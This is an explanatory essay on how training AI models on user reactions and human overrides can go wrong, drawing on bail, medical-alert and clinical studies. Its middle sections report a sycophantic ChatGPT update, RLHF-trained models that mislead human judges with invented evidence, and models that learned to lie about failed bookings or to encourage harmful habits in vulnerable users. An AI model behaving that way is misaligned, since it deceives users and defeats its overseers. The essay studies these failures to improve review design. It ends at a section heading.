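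The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. A developer would need to know how the judges' decisions turned out to identify the better ones, because counting overrides would not distinguish them.

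The bail and child-welfare results are fairly easy to reconcile. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could look up the information the software had got wrong. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so a judge could improve on it only by knowing something else that predicted misconduct. Most judges had extra information but used it badly.

Doctors' overrides can be poor training examples too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a 2026 study, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. In 395 of these they changed to the AI's diagnosis, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. In the other 104 they rejected the AI's diagnosis, and only 31.7% were correct, so a model trained to imitate these overrides would have been given a wrong diagnosis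 about two thirds of the time. More experienced clinicians did better but were still wrong more often than right. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 overrides, senior trainees in 14 of 30, and junior trainees in 8 of 48.

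## What happens once a model is trained on its users' reactions

Once developers train a model on its users' reactions, the model influences its own training data by determining which suggestions people see and by changing what they write and think. It may also learn to get more approval without making better suggestions.

### Suggestions that nobody saw

A salesperson can accept or reject only the draft on the screen, so the log never shows what they would have done with a different one. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affected the study of bail judges, which had no data on what defendants kept in jail would have done if released.

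Suppose an email tool can write a short draft or a long one. It gets 1,000 requests, half of them routine orders and half complaints. It picks the length at random, but the choice is weighted so that 90% of the orders and 10% of the complaints get short drafts.

| Request | Draft | Shown | Accepted | Chance of being shown | Accepted ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Short | 450 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 |
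| Order | Long | 50 | 35 | 0.1 | 350 |
| Complaint | Short | 50 | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Complaint | Long | 450 | 225 | 0.9 | 250 |

In the raw log, salespeople accepted 74% of the short drafts (370 of 500) and 52% of the long ones (260 of 500). But most of the short drafts answered routine orders, which are easier. A developer can correct for this with *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each acceptance by the chance that the tool would show that draft. The last column gives the estimated number of acceptances each kind of draft would have received if the tool had always shown it. The estimates are 500 per 1,000 requests for short drafts and 600 for long ones, so the long drafts are better overall.

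The same weights can estimate the results of a version that nobody has used yet. If r is 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, p is the recorded chance of showing the draft, and π is the chance that the new version would show it, the estimated acceptance rate is the average over the log of

(π ÷ p) × r

A version that always wrote short drafts for orders and long ones for complaints would earn 400 + 250 acceptances, or 65%.

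This works only if the tool sometimes shows each option. If it never showed long drafts for orders, the log would contain no such drafts to weight. Developers therefore need some *exploration*, which means occasionally showing an option that does not look best and recording the probability of showing it. In the example, exploration loses 20 acceptances per 1,000 requests, since the tool got 630 and could have got 650. Exploring less would lose fewer acceptances, but the estimates would be noisier. If the tool showed short drafts for only 1% of complaints, there would be about five of them, and one extra acceptance would raise the estimate for short drafts by 10 percentage points.

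Without exploration, a small initial difference can grow. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier proof that if a city sends officers to each area only in proportion to the crime they discover there, it will eventually send them all to the area that had slightly more crime at the start.

Selective labels are a bigger problem for accept and reject decisions than for some passive data. People can only accept or reject what the tool suggests, but software can record what a programmer typed whether or not the tool suggested anything. When people edit or override a suggestion, they reveal one alternative, their own. Clicks have the same problem as acceptances, because users can't click on a film the service didn't show them.

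### People who have left

Weighting cannot make up for missing data from people who have stopped using the tool. Suppose 80 users accept 30% of suggestions and 20 users accept 10%, and everyone sees the same number. The overall acceptance rate is 26%. If the 20 dissatisfied users switch the tool off, the rate rises to 30%, although the suggestions are no better. Developers who train on the new log will fit the model more closely to people who already liked the tool.

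An old version of a product can end up being used almost entirely by its admirers. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced the model's retirement. That was perhaps 100,000 people, and some objected strongly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. The remaining users' ratings of GPT-4o would probably have been excellent but a poor guide to what everyone else wanted.

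Return visits have an advantage here. They fall when people leave, whereas the acceptance rate may rise.

### Accepted advice that comes back as a label

When a doctor accepts an AI's suggested wording, the wording becomes part of the patient's record. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) warns that nobody can then distinguish it from what clinicians wrote themselves. If developers train the next model on these records, it may learn to repeat the old model's mistakes.

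Adam and colleagues studied a more dangerous version of this loop, in which a wrong prediction changes what happens to the patient. Suppose a model in an intensive care unit wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The clinicians switch to palliative care and the patient dies early, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. Adam and colleagues call the result *error amplification*. In their simulation, the recorded label is

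- "died" if the patient would have died anyway
- "died" with probability p if the patient would have lived but the model predicted death
- "lived" otherwise.

Most of their tests use the worst case, in which p is 1 and every false alarm comes true. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway and the model wrongly flags 20% of the other 900. The records will then show 280 deaths, of which 180 (64%) began as false alarms.

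The researchers used about 31,000 records from a Boston hospital. They trained models on data from 1996 to 1998, then retrained them every year on records that the simulation had altered. When the models started with a 20% false alarm rate, the large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model, because they were better at learning the false labels. With unaltered records, the largest network eventually did better than the simple model, so a developer who compared the two before release could choose the one that would deteriorate faster. The developer might not notice the deterioration after release, because the model can appear stable or even improving when its predictions are checked against the altered records.

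A stricter alarm threshold and human correction both helped. The threshold that initially gave the best balance of missed deaths and false alarms had a false alarm rate of 19%, but a stricter one, with a rate of 9%, gave better results on average after 2002. To simulate human correction, one test kept a random half of the false alarms from altering the records. This slowed the deterioration more than a stricter threshold that halved the number of false alarms, because the threshold removed only the borderline ones. Real reviewers may do less well, since they are probably more likely to miss a convincing mistake than an obvious one.

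The false labels were much harder to find afterwards. Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods on a set of loan records, and none did better than guessing. On the hospital records, the best remedy was a crude one, leaving out every patient the model had flagged when retraining. It also helped to keep the data from before the model was in use. With that data included, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones, but when the researchers trained only on recent records, frequent updates made the model worse. This is a reason to be cautious about rapid retraining on fresh logs alone, although the programmer reactions Cursor collects are quite different from hospital deaths.

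A model can become more biased even as its accuracy rises. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier's training set grew from 50,000 to 500,000 pictures over 90 rounds, and the classifier itself labelled either 50% or 80% of the new pictures. Accuracy rose by 2.4% in the 50% case and 1.6% in the 80% case, because there was more data. But the classifier also labelled a growing share of pictures as dogs, and this bias grew faster in the 80% case.

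### Good advice can spoil the records too

A correct prediction can also mislead the next model. If a model's warning leads doctors to save a patient, the record shows someone with alarming symptoms who survived. A model trained on many such records will underestimate how dangerous those symptoms are without treatment.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation of this effect with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, so it raised more false alarms. According to HealthDay, the researchers held the share of deaths that the model caught at 90%, so it did not catch more deaths in exchange.

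One model's success can also make another model perform worse. A new model for predicting deaths had 8% to 15% lower specificity when doctors had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury. In Eskenazi's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, the lead researcher, Akhil Vaid, recommends that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected.

The effect also makes models harder to monitor. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated clinicians who acted on a model's warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The more often they succeeded, the worse the model's measured accuracy became, though its predictions had not changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that can harm patients even though their measured accuracy does not decline. A hospital that judges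 models only by their measured accuracy could therefore withdraw a useful model and keep a harmful one.

Deaths and recoveries are passive data in that nobody is asked to judge the model. They show why a real outcome, though often the best alternative to people's opinions, is not always a clean label. A log of review actions has one advantage over an ordinary medical record, because it shows which words came from the model and what the doctor did with them. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* proposes measuring the share of training data that AI has influenced and pausing automatic retraining for an audit when it exceeds 15%, though that figure is only a suggested starting point. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) also calls for recording where data came from and keeping authentic clinical data in the training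 set.

AI-written notes can affect other models even without retraining. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested seven language models on patient records containing notes by other language models and found that both padding and excessive diagnosis in those notes affected the models that read them.

### Reviewers who come round to the machine

A suggestion can change the reviewer's mind, so even a sincere judgment may not be independent of the model. In the study of ear diseases, clinicians who first disagreed with the AI usually switched to its diagnosis. Switching was good for most of the patients, but a developer who trains on those final diagnoses is mostly training the model on its own answers.

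Reviewers could become even less critical if the suggestions adapt to them. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested this with people who labelled the opinions in tweets. Some saw suggestions from a fixed model, and others from a model that kept learning from their own labels. After 40 labels, each personal model disagreed with the fixed one on at least ten tweets. However, one person accepted fewer suggestions as the model adapted, and the person whose suggestions had changed least accepted the most in the second round. The people with the fixed model also corrected many of its labels for certain kinds of tweet. This suggests that reviewers can stay critical, but the comparison involves too few people to show how adaptation affects most reviewers.

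Some teams save experts' time with a labelling process that risks leading them to confirm the AI's mistakes. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for marking signs of diabetic eye disease in which experts always start from the AI's marks. A second clinician must review flagged cases, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not measured how often experts confirm a wrong mark. They are particularly concerned about microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are hard to see.

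Edits are especially vulnerable to the model's influence because people tend to keep most of a draft. A salesperson who reads hundreds of an AI tool's emails might also start to write like it. The edit distance would then fall even if the drafts had not improved. Usage data would have the same problem, since a salesperson used to the tool's style would also keep more of its text.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

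The best-known case of a model learning to win approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI started releasing it on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. One update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (flattery and excessive agreement).

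OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The answers and users are the same across the rows, but training now favours flattery. The ratings may still be useful at a lower weight. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

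Before release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations and gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions on live users. The results were generally good, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but most of their concern was about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences and usage, so, like the new training signal, it would favour a flattering model if users enjoy flattery.

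After the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and started to restore an earlier version on Monday. It also changed its release process, promising to treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. Other changes included tests for sycophancy, more weight on expert testers' impressions, and an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

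### Choosing the version that people come back to

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, adds details about how OpenAI chose the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

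OpenAI used return visits to help choose between finished versions of the model, but this account does not show that it trained the model on them. Choosing is also a form of optimisation, however, and a company that repeatedly releases the version with the most return visits will tend to end up with models that bring people back, for good reasons or bad ones.

The two accounts differ slightly on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked, whereas OpenAI describes several changes that may have combined to cause it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the restored version, known as GG, was too flattering, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A product can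 therefore become more sycophantic over several updates, and a comparison with the previous version may not show how much it has changed overall.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help if it means asking people later whether the advice was good. Counting return visits would not be enough, since HH also did well on that measure.

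In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, training that rewards frequent use would give some of its highest rewards for users who are doing worst.

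OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users complained that it was cold. Four employees said that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

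### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Flattery is fairly easy to notice once users start complaining. It would be harder to notice a model that had learned to make wrong answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this with real people. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and a second model, trained to imitate human judgments, gave the reward. They tried two versions of this reward model, one trained on judgments about this task and the other on general preferences between chatbots. In the second task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated people in a pilot study, who had usually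 checked programs with two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training | Change in overall approval |
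|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

People approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. Some of these programs passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they were not being lazy.

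However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true. About a third of the programming problems were also incomplete.

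Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the story questions with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave both models the full story and made some smaller changes. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying about the same. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, so access to the full story accounted for most of the gain. They did not rerun the other two setups or repeat the tests with people.

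The original experiment is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. It better supports the narrower claim that a model can improve its score by becoming more persuasive when the source of the reward cannot check the facts, and that real people may then believe it. A reviewer who has not opened the patient's file is in much the same position as a reward model without access to the story. Giving reviewers the information they need may improve their decisions, and it also changes what the model learns from them.

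### Models that targeted a few users

Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and think it is greater with feedback from users than from paid evaluators. Carroll had already studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

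| What the user wanted | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Support for a harmful habit | Encouragement | Encourage the habit |
| A booking, which failed out of sight | Hearing nothing about the failure | Lie that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Advice that led the user to try it and enjoy it | Leave out the dangers |
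| An answer to a political question | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. In a more realistic version of the first setting, only 2% of users did, and the rest preferred honest advice. The model learned to use details in the conversation to distinguish the two groups, and encouraged harmful behaviour only with the vulnerable 2%.

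Even a small group of vulnerable users is enough for training to favour a model that targets them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose honest advice earns a good rating from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns a good rating from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable ones. With 98 ordinary users and two vulnerable ones, a model that is always honest gets an average of 78.8 good ratings, and one that always encourages gets 11.6. A model that is honest with ordinary users and encourages vulnerable ones gets 80.2. A developer who looks only at the total sees a slight improvement.

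Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but training still rewarded subtler deception. The model learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

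All of these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the behaviour was unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters if even a few real people reward harmful answers. They found similar behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over longer conversations was too unstable to show whether manipulation would get worse.

Users are easier to manipulate than paid evaluators because they may reveal their beliefs, worries and weaknesses during the conversation. A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most people. Personalisation makes what users reveal more useful, for both good and bad purposes. OpenAI has seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse.

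Accept and reject decisions about practical work should be harder to exploit than ratings of a conversation, if users can see when the work has failed. A programmer who accepts a flattering explanation still has to fix the broken code. But the booking experiment shows that this protection does little when the failure is hidden, and Composer's needless questions show that a model can exploit usage data too.

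Return visits are also harder to audit than approvals. A thumbs-up or an acceptance applies to one output, so a developer can ask an expert or another model whether that output deserved it. A return visit may result from weeks of conversations. If someone returns because the model has made them dependent on it, there may be no single output that a filter could remove.

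## How to design review so that people can correct the machine

In many of these experiments, reviewers missed mistakes because they could not see the relevant facts or had little reason to look for them. Companies can show reviewers those facts and give them more reason to look, which would stop more mistakes from reaching customers and patients and improve the training data.

### What a reviewer needs

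Reviewers should know the subject and care about the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine experiments and no evidence of it in four others. In all four, experts worked on tasks that fitted their jobs. Three of the nine also tested experts on their usual kind of work, and found much weaker bias. Five of the remaining six used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task or special knowledge of it. The experts differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so the comparison can't show which matters more. A company can find reviewers who have both by, for example, sending drafts about refunds to the people who deal with refunds.

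Even an expert needs to see the evidence behind an answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from a language model that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, they still answered correctly 21.8% of the time if it gave neither sources nor an explanation, 31.8% with only sources, 17.2% with only an explanation, and 23.1% with both. Adding an explanation therefore cancelled most of the benefit of the sources. Sources give the reader something to check the answer against, but a good explanation can make a wrong answer more believable.

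Explanations may do less harm when people can easily check the evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Most participants (64%) opened both passages every time, and only three never opened any. Explanations did not make these participants rely more on the AI's mistakes. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests testing explanations that give the case for and against a claim without recommending a decision. For the salesperson's email, the simplest improvement would be to show the stock record beside the sentence promising Friday delivery.

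Reviewers need enough time to check each draft. If it takes 40 seconds to open an order record and compare it with the draft, a reviewer who must approve a draft every 30 seconds cannot check them all. Findings on the effect of time pressure are mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites one study in which people in a hurry relied more on automation and another in which they relied less.

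People must also be able to reject a suggestion without being penalised, and extra work alone can be a penalty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took more effort. In many tools, one click accepts a suggestion, but rejecting it opens a form that asks for a reason. A company that wants reasons could ask for them after a random sample of both acceptances and rejections, so that rejecting takes no more effort than accepting.

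Reviewers should be given items that are large enough to judge and few enough to read. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, perhaps because plans are easier to judge. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research by Ancker and colleagues, who found that the more alerts doctors received per visit, the less attention they gave to each. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per hospital stay. Reviewers later classified 92% of them as clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per stay that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts.

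Finally, reviewers need a way to answer "I cannot tell". Otherwise they have to guess, and the log records the guess as a judgment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so they were mostly postponing the decision. Another 182 times, they chose "remind me next visit". A developer who treated all 742 overrides as disagreement would teach the next model that the advice was usually wrong. These figures show that doctors want to defer some decisions, but they don't show that being able to defer improves the decisions doctors do make. Busy reviewers might also defer cases to avoid work, so someone has to follow up on those cases.

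### Making people think before they accept

People may not look at evidence even when it is on the screen. *Cognitive forcing functions* are design features that interrupt a quick decision and push people to think about it. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

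*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 online workers. The workers picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table combines the results for these three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly.

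| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people working without AI still did much better. Across all meals, the forcing designs brought almost no improvement. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people using these designs must have done about five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The forcing designs may still be better for collecting training data, because they make people's choices depend more on whether the suggestion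 was right.

The workers found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review screen by user preference might therefore pick the one that lets through the most mistakes. For a reviewer who handles 200 drafts a day, a 30-second wait before each one also adds up to an hour and 40 minutes.

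The forcing designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. On the full task, which included finding the best replacement, the first group's share of correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. The others' share rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

A newer experiment used a task closer to editing an email. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four contained a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an invalid conclusion, and an unsuitable structure for the proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a brief reason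 for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Half of the suggestions were sound, so these rates mean that 55% of the suggestions accepted by the group that gave no reasons were sound, compared with 68% in the group that gave reasons. Students who did not accept everything needed about 37 seconds per suggestion instead of 15. A third group could accept the whole list with one click, and 32% did. Almost the same share accepted everything when students had to decide on each suggestion separately. Breaking a list into separate decisions may therefore do little unless people have to think about each one.

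Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Students defended flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary". Most students who rejected the invalid conclusion correctly explained what was wrong with it, but for the irrelevant data source and the unsuitable structure, many said only that the change was unnecessary. Writing a reason can make someone more selective even if the reason doesn't give the developer a reliable description of the fault.

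Both experiments were short, and people who write reasons all day may soon start pasting in a stock phrase. A company could limit the extra effort to decisions where a mistake would be expensive, plus a small random sample of the rest. The random sample would supply better training data without slowing down every review.

### Hospital alerts that doctors override

Hospitals have decades of experience with suggestions that people refuse. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that the patient is allergic to it, that it interacts with another drug, or that the dose is too high. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. In the studies where experts assessed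 the overrides, they judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |

The ranges are wide partly because the hospitals used different alerts and the researchers applied different criteria. But the share of overrides that are appropriate can vary just as much within a single study. Nanji and colleagues found that 92% of overrides were appropriate for allergy alerts, but only 12% for drug interaction alerts. A model trained to show fewer of the alerts that doctors override would drop some useless allergy warnings, but also some interaction warnings that doctors should have heeded.

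The experts who judged these overrides mostly agreed (0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). They had access to the patient's records and to written criteria, so this kind of audit seems much more reliable than asking people to rate a translated product title. Some of the checking could be automated. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of drugs that patients have already received to find allergy alerts that are probably false.

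### What irritated comments revealed

Doctors can often type a comment when they override an alert. At Partners Healthcare, a hospital group in Boston, a student noticed that some of these comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then investigated whether the complaints were justified.

One alert was supposed to warn doctors when a patient taking the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or had gone 90 days without a potassium test. A doctor wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" (K is the symbol for potassium, and the alert's limit was 3.0). The software was misreading records in which the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Comments on another alert included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". That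 alert recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed the drug under a different class.

A model trained only on the overrides would probably have learned to show the digoxin alert less often, even when patients did have low potassium. People found the fault by reading the comments, so they could remove the false alarms and keep the valid alerts.

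Of the 282 alert rules in use, 120 had at least ten comments. Aaron and colleagues read a sample of those comments and compared them with the patients' records and the logic of the rules. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement, so at least 75 of the 282 (27%) had a fault. The true number may be higher, because this method cannot find faults in rules that nobody comments on.

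They also tested three ways to decide which rules to investigate first. Because 75 of the 120 rules had faults, a random list of 20 would contain about 12 faulty ones.

| How the rules were ranked | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained program flagged | 17 |

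The content of the comments was therefore a useful guide, although their number was not. The trained program needed someone to label a sample of comments for every rule and did only slightly better than the list of words that signal irritation. The hospital group used neither to choose which comments to read. Comments averaged only 25 characters, so its staff now receive all of them in a daily email, with those that sound irritated highlighted. For hospitals with too many to read, *Why do users override alerts?* proposes using a language model to summarise them.

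Reasons that people are required to give can be much less informative. The *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. The log had no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% the reason was "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. People typed their own text for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". The angry comments in Boston were probably useful because people wrote them when they had something to say.

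### Cleaning up the alerts at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville turned this kind of investigation into a staff competition called Clickbusters. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted 1.5% of all alerts shown and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

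Volunteers chose alerts to investigate. They read override comments, looked at cases where colleagues had overridden the alert, reviewed the medical evidence, and consulted both specialists and the people who received the alert most often. They then proposed changes, which the hospital tested before release. Volunteers earned points based on how much work they had done and how burdensome and complex the alert was, and the winners received a golden mouse trophy.

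In two rounds during 2020, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, switched off ten and left 32 unchanged. Weekly alerts fell by about 71,000, or roughly 15%, after adjustment for other changes over the same period. More than half of that reduction came from switching off a single unnecessary alert about managing chronic diseases. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and volunteers each spent between two and more than 20 hours on it. McCoy and colleagues showed that the programme reduced interruptions, but they did not measure whether it made patients safer.

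At the Mayo Clinic, another American hospital group, a few alerts also accounted for many of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. One reminded doctors to verify a patient's medicines, but it could appear before the pharmacist had finished the previous step, and doctors overrode it 99% of the time. Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, suddenly drew many more overrides in April 2023. Engineers found no error in the software, but interviews with staff linked the increase partly to the clinic's recent decision to stop requiring everyone to wear masks. A developer who looked only at the log might have blamed the alert's design.

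These hospitals improved their alerts by having people find the causes of overrides and rewrite the rules, not by training a model on the overrides. Developers of AI tools could also look for such causes and fix them before any training, since removing a bug is better than teaching a model to work around it.

### Recording reviews so that a model can learn from them

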